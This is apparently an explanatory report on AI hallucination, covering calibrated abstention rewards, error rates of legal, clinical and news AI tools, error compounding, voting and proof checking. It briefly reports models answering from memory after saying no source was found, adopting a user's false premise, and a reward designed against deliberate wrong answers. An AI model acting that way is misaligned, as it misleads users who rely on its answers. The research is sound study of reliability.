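Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, gives the lowest average penalty when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it reports 0.7, it loses 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 points on average. If it claims certainty, it loses 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. It would also lose more than 0.21 with any other report.

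The term 2*y* prevents a model from getting full marks by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues prove that with any weight above 1 on being right, greater accuracy raises the score.

The user's software applies the threshold only after training. It displays the answer if the model's reported confidence meets the threshold, and otherwise displays "I don't know". An advertising agency and a hospital could use the same model, with the threshold set at 50% for the agency and 99% for the hospital.

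With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The seven-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, but that result comes from a single training run. For both models, the researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

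Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second one to judge its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They collected 8,000 of its answers, marked each right or wrong, and trained a copy of the model to predict the mark. On new trivia questions, the system showed an answer only if its predicted probability of being right exceeded a threshold, which was 0.65 in half of the tests and 0.85 in the rest.

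Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, this selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The true error rates were probably lower, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers that were worded differently. In the same study, several versions of reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across training runs, although those runs used far less training than a commercial developer could run.

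### Signals of not knowing

These methods work only if something inside the model differs between its right and wrong answers, and there is good evidence that something does. The simplest signal is the probability a model gives to the words of its own answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured this probability in six small open models. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher average probability 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

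They then used this signal to train the model to say "I'm not sure" when its confidence was low and to repeat its own answer otherwise. This training didn't require knowing which answers were right. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate among answers fell from 45% to 16%, with the trained model answering 38% of questions. Training that used the correct answers gave about the same result.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten open models decide whether to answer a question. Before writing the first word of a reply, a model scores every possible first token. The researchers compared the highest score for a token that would begin an answer with the highest for one that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The answer token's score, relative to the abstention token's, was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, so the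 models had some information about which questions were answerable. But the answer token still scored higher than the abstention token on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of each model's components. Those that push toward answering mostly act early in the computation, while those that push toward abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small program that read these components directly chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin. It also cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13% of answerable questions.

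This supports OpenAI's view that a model can recognize some of its limits, and counts against Marcus's view that a model understands its own output too superficially to do so. But the study covers only questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. Recognizing such questions may be easier than noticing a mistake in the answer to an answerable one.

### Models often ignore a stated threshold

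If models carry such a signal, asking for the right amount of caution might be enough to get it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with the wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, mainly on four small open models, each at three stages of training.

At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but the rate fell slightly, by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

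Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely changed when the threshold did. Some larger models, such as Qwen3-14B, handled this comparison better, but when they answered questions themselves, they abstained about as often whatever the threshold was.

Training one of the models to follow thresholds of 50% and 90% worked badly on thresholds it hadn't seen. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. The training was also fragile. At a threshold of 75% the model answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. A hospital could easily include such a line in its instructions to keep the output tidy.

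These models had up to 32 billion parameters. The leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold, but they scored below zero at high penalties, which suggests that they have a milder form of the same problem.

### What abstention can't remove

Moon found that applying the threshold outside the model gave better control. A program asked the model whether its answer was right, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if that probability was too low. The last four rows of this table show the results, next to those of the other methods:

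| Model | Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Answers once | 99% | 28% | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Abstains if two answers disagree | 70% | 13% | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No extra training | 85% | 62% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-level reward | 52% | 40% | 31 |
| Qwen3-14B | Threshold stated in the question | 79% | 43% | 45 |
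| Qwen3-14B | Filter using its own confidence | 20% | 23% | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | Trained selector | 31% | 14.5% | 26 |
| Small open models (average) | Answer everything | 100% | 53% | 47 |
| Small open models (average) | Outside threshold of 50% | 46% | 29% | 33 |
| Small open models (average) | Outside threshold of 75% | 17% | 18% | 14 |
| Small open models (average) | Outside threshold of 90% | 4% | 11% | 4 |

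The question sets differ, so only rows for the same model are comparable. Some figures are calculated from rounded results.

Models can often make the first large cut in wrong answers while losing few right ones. Llama's wrong answers fell by more than half, with a loss of one right answer per 100 questions. Further cuts lose more right answers. The small models lost more than nine tenths of theirs when the share of their answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 11%. Newer commercial models do better, but their error rates are also far from 0.2%. On a different test, about 4% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers were wrong when it answered half the questions.

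Errors remain because a model can be as confident in a false belief as in a true one. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and is confident and right on 700, unsure of 200, and confident but wrong on 100, perhaps because its training text repeated a mistake or has gone out of date. If it abstains on the 200, 100 of its 800 answers are still wrong, or 12.5%. Raising the confidence threshold for answering won't help if the model is equally confident in its true and false beliefs, because it will remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. To reach an error rate of 0.2%, the model would have to get rid of 99 of the 100 wrong answers and keep all 700 right ones.

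Gemini 3 Pro gave the same wrong answer twice to 9% of the SimpleQA questions, about a third of its original errors. Some of these answers were probably guesses that happened to match, and asking a third or fourth time might expose them. The model would repeat the rest no matter how many times it was asked.

Asaria and colleagues report a worse result for their small models. After training, 36% of all questions still got a wrong answer that was too confident for the signal to flag. That figure must come from a much looser setting than their result for Llama at 38% coverage, where about 6% of questions got a wrong answer. Their method also trains the model to repeat its confident mistakes.

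The number of errors that count as confident depends on how good the confidence estimate is. Terven and colleagues trained a selector on answers marked right or wrong, so it could pick up patterns that the model's own confidence missed. It selected more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Better estimates will probably reduce confident errors further, but even a perfect reading of the model's internal state wouldn't flag an outdated drug dose, which can only be corrected with information from outside the model.

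### The cost of abstaining and why laboratories differ

Staff have to answer the questions a model doesn't. If the pharmacy asks 3,000 questions a day and the model answers 70% of them, pharmacists must look up answers to the other 900. At two minutes each, that is 30 hours of work a day. The model will also tend to abstain on the hard questions, which staff most want help with. A buyer should also check why a model declines. Ravikumar distinguishes abstaining because the answer is uncertain from refusing because a safety policy forbids answering, and a hospital could get many safety refusals on questions about overdoses.

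Laboratories differ in how they weigh wrong answers against abstentions. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without assigning numbers. A model that abstains below 10% confidence and one that abstains below 90% could both fit that ranking. Horokh and Rizzo note that Anthropic has used the net score, which has a confidence threshold of 50%. Google's recent Gemini 4 Argon abstains far more than its rivals.

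Part of the explanation is probably commercial. A general chatbot gets questions from both quiz players and pharmacists and usually can't tell how much harm a mistake would do, so its developer has to choose a compromise between answering and abstaining. Most users ask low-stakes questions and may see frequent abstention as a defect. Developers also advertise accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, although the test's designers had not intended that.

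Reporting a confidence score with each answer would let buyers choose their own thresholds, but they would have to check the scores on their own questions. When Terven and colleagues applied their selector to a second set of general-knowledge questions without adjusting it, 43% of the answers it released were marked wrong, and it scored below a system that always abstains. Moon found a similar failure when applying an outside threshold from one set of trivia questions to another.

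For one small model, Moon also measured how many questions with known answers are needed to set an outside threshold of 75%. With 100 questions, the system did worse than abstaining on everything, and with 200 it did slightly better. A hospital that wanted a threshold of 99.8% would need thousands of questions, because it would have to find enough mistakes among the model's most confident answers to estimate their error rate.

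## Giving models sources to answer from

Grounding can supply facts missing from a model's training text, such as a drug dose that changed last month. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the year a court case was decided. A grounded system looks up the case in a legal database and passes the entry to the model, which only has to copy the year.

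Independent tests have found that models given sources to answer from hallucinate much more often than legal publishers claimed. In early 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, said that providing sources cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

### How a grounded answer goes wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system typically turns the user's question into a search query, retrieves passages from a collection of documents, has the model write an answer from those passages, and attaches citations.

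Sometimes the search finds nothing relevant, because the collection lacks the answer or the answer is worded differently from the query. The system should then report that it found no answer. In Vals AI's legal research test, *VLAIR*, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a judgment and then answered from memory anyway. Recent models are better at recognizing when a document lacks the answer. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* used 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a figure that a long document does not contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, passed every time, while GPT-5.5 passed 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81%.

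The search may also return the wrong document, because most systems rank passages by how closely their text resembles the query. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeats an example from Magesh and colleagues, who asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes of fact in criminal trials. It relied on a definition of the unrelated term "moral turpitude". Outdated sources are harder to spot, because nothing in the text of an old opinion shows that a later court overruled it. Lexis+ AI also applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

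A model can also misread the right kind of passage. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked which American states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's survey tool wrongly named 20 states, in some cases because it mistook a law on deducting child support for permission to deduct food stamp debts. A model may also follow the user instead of the sources. When a question wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the decision legalizing same-sex marriage, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI accepted the assumption and added more false details.

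A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly cited the paper introducing the SimpleQA test but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper says the answers should not change over time. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether the authority cited for each important claim supports it and applies in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

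Sometimes the source itself is wrong. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added AI-written material to old hospital records and had models summarize them. The summaries repeated tentative diagnoses from that material that the record did not support, and standard quality measures did not detect them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a clinician who reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses judged only 14 to be unsupported. But a summary can be false even when it is faithful to the record, and this will matter more as AI writes more of the record.

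### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal AI tools in 2024. They wrote more than 200 questions, registered their method in advance, and checked the responses by hand. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval.

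These rates are percentages of all questions, including those that got an incomplete response, meaning one that did not address the question or gave no citations. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of all questions accurately, and about 21% of its complete answers were wrong. Westlaw answered 42% accurately, and about 44% of its complete answers were wrong. Ask Practical Law AI looked as safe as Lexis+ AI by the first measure, but more than 60% of its responses were incomplete, and over 40% of the rest were wrong.

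The vendors have since replaced or updated those products, so the percentages are history. The newer tools still make mistakes, though. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*

The closest recent successor is the test by Afane and colleagues, two of whom come from the same Stanford group. It has 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws, with answers from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and LexisNexis's got 64%, where random guessing would get about half. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes 596 times, while LexisNexis's found only 29% of the laws it should have. LexisNexis's tool also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

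STARA, a research tool that members of the team had helped build, got 83%. The comparison was not entirely fair to Westlaw, because its tool accepts only 300 characters and the researchers had to shorten the background they supplied with each question. They also checked the answer key more thoroughly for STARA than for Westlaw, which raised STARA's score to 92%. A smaller check of Westlaw's answers suggests that its score would have risen little, since only five of 47 apparent false positives on three questions turned out to be correct.

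The check found that 135 of the 181 laws STARA had reported beyond those in the government survey were real. By the published figures, the department's lawyers, who spend more than six months on each survey, had missed about one in six of the relevant provisions. STARA missed about one in nine. A well-designed grounded system was therefore more complete than the professionals, while two products that lawyers were already paying for did far worse.

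Vals AI's results are more favorable to commercial tools. Law firms supplied 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had written them. In July 2025, three specialist legal products averaged 80% accuracy. ChatGPT, which searched the open web, also scored 80%, although its citations scored six points lower. Practicing lawyers working without AI scored lower than all four tools. However, vendors could withdraw before publication, LexisNexis and Westlaw did not take part, and the lawyers may have lost marks because their answers were shorter.

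A randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues provides better evidence that retrieval itself helps. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) summarizes the trial, which gave legal tasks to 127 law students. Those using Vincent AI, a tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students with no AI. Those using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval did better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

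Even when a system makes few errors per claim, many of its answers can contain an error. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems, pairing two search methods with four models, on the EU's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code. In the best system, which used GPT-5, only 1.5% of claims about the regulation lacked support, but answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On the civil code, where answers were shorter, 1.2% of claims and 8% of answers had this problem. With the other search method and the same model, the share of answers about the regulation with an unsupported claim rose to 36%, so a buyer who knows which model a product uses still knows little about its error rate.

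### Summaries of hospital records

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues that evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool built into hospital record software, across seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual units and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. On average, that is about seven of the roughly 60 units in each summary.

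The 12% is therefore the share of details, not of summaries or patients, that a program flagged. The researchers compared the program's verdicts with physicians' on five summaries, and the two agreed on 97% of 295 units. Disagreement on the other 3% is large compared with a rate of 12%. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to about 15%, if every one was a missed error, before allowing for the small sample. The percentage also doesn't measure how many of the flagged details could have hurt anyone.

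Even 9% is far too high for a tool whose output doctors might skim. The tool also used, on average, only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, so a good summary doesn't need all of them, but readers of the summary can't tell whether the other 94% held something important. When the researchers had the tool summarize the same material again, only 38% of the pairs of summaries had the same meaning.

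Some of this neglect comes from engineering limits. An earlier Epic tool, described in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, selected certain types of note and could process only 8,192 tokens (about 6,000 words), including the summary. A complicated patient's record can be many times longer. Newer models can read much more at once.

Models make errors even when search isn't the problem. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Most of the errors were minor. The average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors across the study scored 4 or more.

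In a more recent pilot at Stanford, an AI agent drafted discharge summaries overnight. According to epocrates, omissions came up most often, at 25%, and factual errors came second, at 20%. Invented material was rare, at 2%, and nobody reported a citation error. Many of the missing items came from events after the draft or from laboratory data stored outside the notes, so a better model would have missed them too. TechTarget reports that physicians could identify the omissions on review and that the omissions did not change immediate treatment decisions. The pilot was small, but made-up content was less common in it than the popular view of AI would suggest.

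### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) repeated the BBC's study of news answers on a larger scale. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. That figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20% of answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%.

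Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The full EBU/BBC report noted improvements since the BBC's first study but cautioned against comparing the two studies directly, because many more publishers took part in the second. All these assistants now run on newer models, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of error to look for than of how often they occur now.

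### Long conversations with and without search

In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues tested the same models with and without web search. They wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, a grading system opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked whether each one existed and supported the claim. For programming, it counted responses with invented packages or functions.

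| Subject | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 34% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| Research papers | 75% | 53% | 84% | 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 74% | 49% | 86% | 29% |
| Programming | 32% | 16% | 26% | 29% |
| Average | 54% | 38% | 60% | 30% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by almost a third. GPT-5.2's legal rate rose two points with search, but that means little because its rate without search ranged from 26% to 34% depending on how long it reasoned.

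These numbers are much worse than the single-digit rates for ordinary ChatGPT use, partly because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and partly because they counted any claim that its cited source did not support, even if it was true. The grader agreed with people on 88% of judgments about support, while the two people agreed with each other on 93%. The models date from late 2025.

Errors can also persist through a long conversation. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared in later replies, because the model used its own earlier text as a source.

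### What search fixes and what it leaves

Giving a model sources lets it read the answer instead of recalling it. Models are better at reading than at recall, and people can check the answer against the source. The gain is large for short questions with a clear answer on the web. GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. With reasoning and web search, it reached 95%, on a test where about 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong.

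Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports large gains on Google's FACTS benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31% on questions from memory and 73% on questions with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and 84%. When the models had to answer from a supplied document, Gemini scored 69% and Claude 62%. These scores suggest that models can still make mistakes when given the right document, though they don't prove that reading is harder than recall, because the parts of the benchmark use different questions.

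Critics reply that grounding moves the errors into retrieval and interpretation, and makes false claims look sourced. HalluHard provides data to test this. Without search, 28% of GPT-5.2's claims about research papers had a faulty reference, compared with 6% with search. Subtracting these figures from the totals in the table gives the share of all claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. For GPT-5.2, that share barely changed, from 47% without search to 46% with it. For Claude, it fell from 45% to 23%.

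The critics are right about the errors that remain, but grounding did more than relocate errors, because the total fell substantially for both models. The remaining errors take longer to find. Anyone can discover in a minute that a paper does not exist, but checking whether it supports a claim requires reading it. The two postgraduates who checked HalluHard's grader spent about ten hours on some 120 claims. If a law firm responds to the fake-citation scandals only by confirming that every case exists, it will catch the kind of error that search has already made rarer and miss real cases that don't support the claims they are cited for.

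### Judging a grounded system

A buyer can't tell from a single accuracy score which part of a system needs fixing. Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks 1,000 questions. The search finds the right passage for 950, and the model misreads 10 of those. For the other 50, the model abstains on 20 and answers 30 from memory, all wrongly. That is 40 errors in 980 answers, or 4.1%. A model that never misread a passage would still make 30 errors. If the pharmacy kept the same model but made it abstain whenever the search failed, the error rate would drop to about 1%.

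To measure retrieval, pharmacists can mark the passages needed for each test question and count how often the search returns the current version of those passages. They should then give the model the right passages by hand and ask again, since any remaining errors come from how it reads them. Some questions should have no answer in the collection, and some should contain a false assumption. Das and colleagues found that, among their hand-written questions, those with false assumptions were especially likely to produce unsupported claims.

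The pharmacy has to measure support claim by claim, by opening the cited passage and checking whether it establishes what the answer says. It should also report the result per answer, because errors that are rare among claims can affect many answers, as when Das and colleagues' 1.5% became 20%. It needs to record separately whether each supported claim is true, because a faithful quotation from last year's dosing table would pass the support test even if the dose has since changed.

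Omissions need a different method, because there is nothing in the answer to check. Before reading a summary of a patient's record, a doctor can list the facts it must contain. If doctors list ten facts for each of 200 patients and the system leaves out 60 of the 2,000, the omission rate is 3%. The hospital can also see whether the missing facts were serious, such as penicillin allergies, or minor, such as old ankle sprains.

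## Checking answers before anyone relies on them

A legal brief or a patient's discharge letter can easily contain a hundred factual claims, and a single false one can do harm. If each claim is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, a document of *n* claims has no errors with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 100 claims | 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
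| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets one claim in 100 wrong would write an error-free document of 100 claims only 37% of the time. To write one 99% of the time, it could get only one claim in 10,000 wrong. For the best legal system that Das and colleagues tested, the same calculation predicts a faulty claim in about 24% of answers, fairly close to the 20% they found.

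Current models make far more than one error per 10,000 claims, so anyone who uses them for long documents needs a way to find errors in the output.

### LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a language model's answer becomes less likely to be correct with each token it writes. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reproduces his reasoning. Each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, "assuming independence of errors". He concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If *e* were 0.1%, a 1,000-token page would be correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token report almost never.

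This assumes that every token is equally risky and that a model can't recover from a mistake. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that grammar and context all but determine most tokens, so the risk is concentrated in a few key ones. If a text has *k* key tokens, the formula becomes:

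probability of no error = (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>other</sub>)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

Suppose a 1,000-token letter contains 20 key tokens, such as names and doses, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the other tokens are never wrong. The whole letter would be correct 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% chance of being wrong. This reply reduces LeCun's problem but doesn't remove it, because the probability of a correct letter still falls exponentially as the number of key tokens grows.

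The assumption that errors are permanent is the weaker of the two. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but doubts that it applies to systems where a checking program guides the model. Such a system can discard a faulty step and try again.

Without a check, one mistake can also lead to more. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model that has made a mistake may keep making them, as if its task were to continue an incorrect text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. The error rate at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)<sup>*t* − 1</sup>, where *q* is the rate with no earlier mistakes and *c* is the influence of earlier ones. With *q* at 0.1% and *c* at 1%, the rate at step 100 would be 0.27%. These values are only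 illustrative, since nobody fitted the formula to data.

LeCun's argument is therefore a fair warning about models that write at length without anything to catch their errors, but it doesn't show that long work must fail. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about computer-checked mathematics. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of getting every line right would be about one in 400,000.

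### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests how far error correction can go, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models that had to write out the whole solution at once usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but failed completely with more. The researchers chose 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

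The system gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a long reply was usually a sign of muddled reasoning. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

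If a single reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the answer that first gets *k* votes ahead is right with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a required lead of three votes, the system should choose a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so it should complete the million moves about 99.9% of the time. With an error rate of 1% and the same lead, it would succeed only 34% of the time, but requiring a lead of four votes would raise that to 99%. Greater reliability takes few extra votes per move here because the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the actual run the system made no errors, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

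The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The method's designers could supply the whole strategy in advance, and everything needed for a move fits in a short prompt. A program can also tell whether two answers match. The model's mistakes were close to random too. When the researchers ran it twice on 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

Voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, and can make the mistake more frequent. Suppose a model gives the correct dose of a drug 40% of the time and the same outdated dose 60% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the correct dose wins only 23% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors are an open problem, and that some important tasks may not divide into small enough steps. The method looks more promising for jobs like copying laboratory values from a record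 into a table, where each step is small and the record contains the answer.

### Whether agents grow more dependable as they grow more capable

Most agents don't have such a vote at every step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two years of progress had made agents more dependable as well as more accurate. The Princeton group tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, simulated software faults and asked the agents how confident they were.

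In Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, agents' accuracy climbed steadily, but their overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on the structured airline tasks and barely any on the open-ended research tasks. Agents handled software faults well, but many still did worse when someone merely rephrased the request. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

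The group designed its score to be separate from accuracy, so this is not evidence that agents make as many errors as they did two years ago. For consistency, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five attempts and 0.36 if it succeeds in four, but it also scores 1 if it fails all five. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36.

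Recent models were better calibrated, but on the research tasks they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in everything is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the fifth of its work that failed.

Newer models show a similar gap. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) covers a November benchmark of 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of emails and receipts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with a success rate of 62.5%. It completed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. If its failures had been random, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%. It failed about a quarter of the tasks every time, so running the agent again may not expose those failures.

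The benchmark is strict, so an agent can fail even when its answer is right. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts at the restaurant task, but only 152 attempts met every requirement. Another 331 failed only because the agent didn't identify the documents behind its choice. This omission matters because a person who doesn't know which documents an agent used has to search the folder again to check its answer.

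Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents need higher reliability when nobody reviews their work before it takes effect. They say AI coding assistants are widely used despite making mistakes because people review their output. Some checks, however, protect an agent's user far more than others.

### Proof checkers

The strongest check available is a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which is also a programming language. A person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. It doesn't matter how fluent the proof is or how many attempts failed before it.

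OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows what the check adds. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena, but none of the three withdrawn did. Those three are less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, though that counts only errors found within a day.

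A Lean check establishes the theorem written in the code, which may not be the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The same care applies to OpenAI's newest result, a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. The accompanying papers also assert that there are infinitely many.

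Even an expert can slightly misstate a theorem. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but if a misstatement happened to be true and easy to prove, Lean would accept the proof. For some advanced results, a reader has to check thousands of lines of definitions to be sure what the theorem says. Lean has also had a bug in its logical core, although de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out that other programs can check exported proofs independently.

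Proof checking used to be too laborious for most research. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have their own papers verified. The method also works for software. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input.

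A hospital could use the same approach to prove that its dosing software applies a formula correctly to every patient weight. The proof would not show that the formula is right for the drug, since that depends on clinical trials. Most of the facts that doctors and lawyers rely on also depend on evidence rather than logic, so they need other checks.

### Second models

The cheapest general check is to have another model look for mistakes. Using several checkers works much better if they miss different errors. If three checkers each independently miss 10% of errors, all three miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose all three miss the same 5% of errors, perhaps because those mistakes appear all over the web, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. Together they miss about 5.1% of errors, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot won't bring that below 5%.

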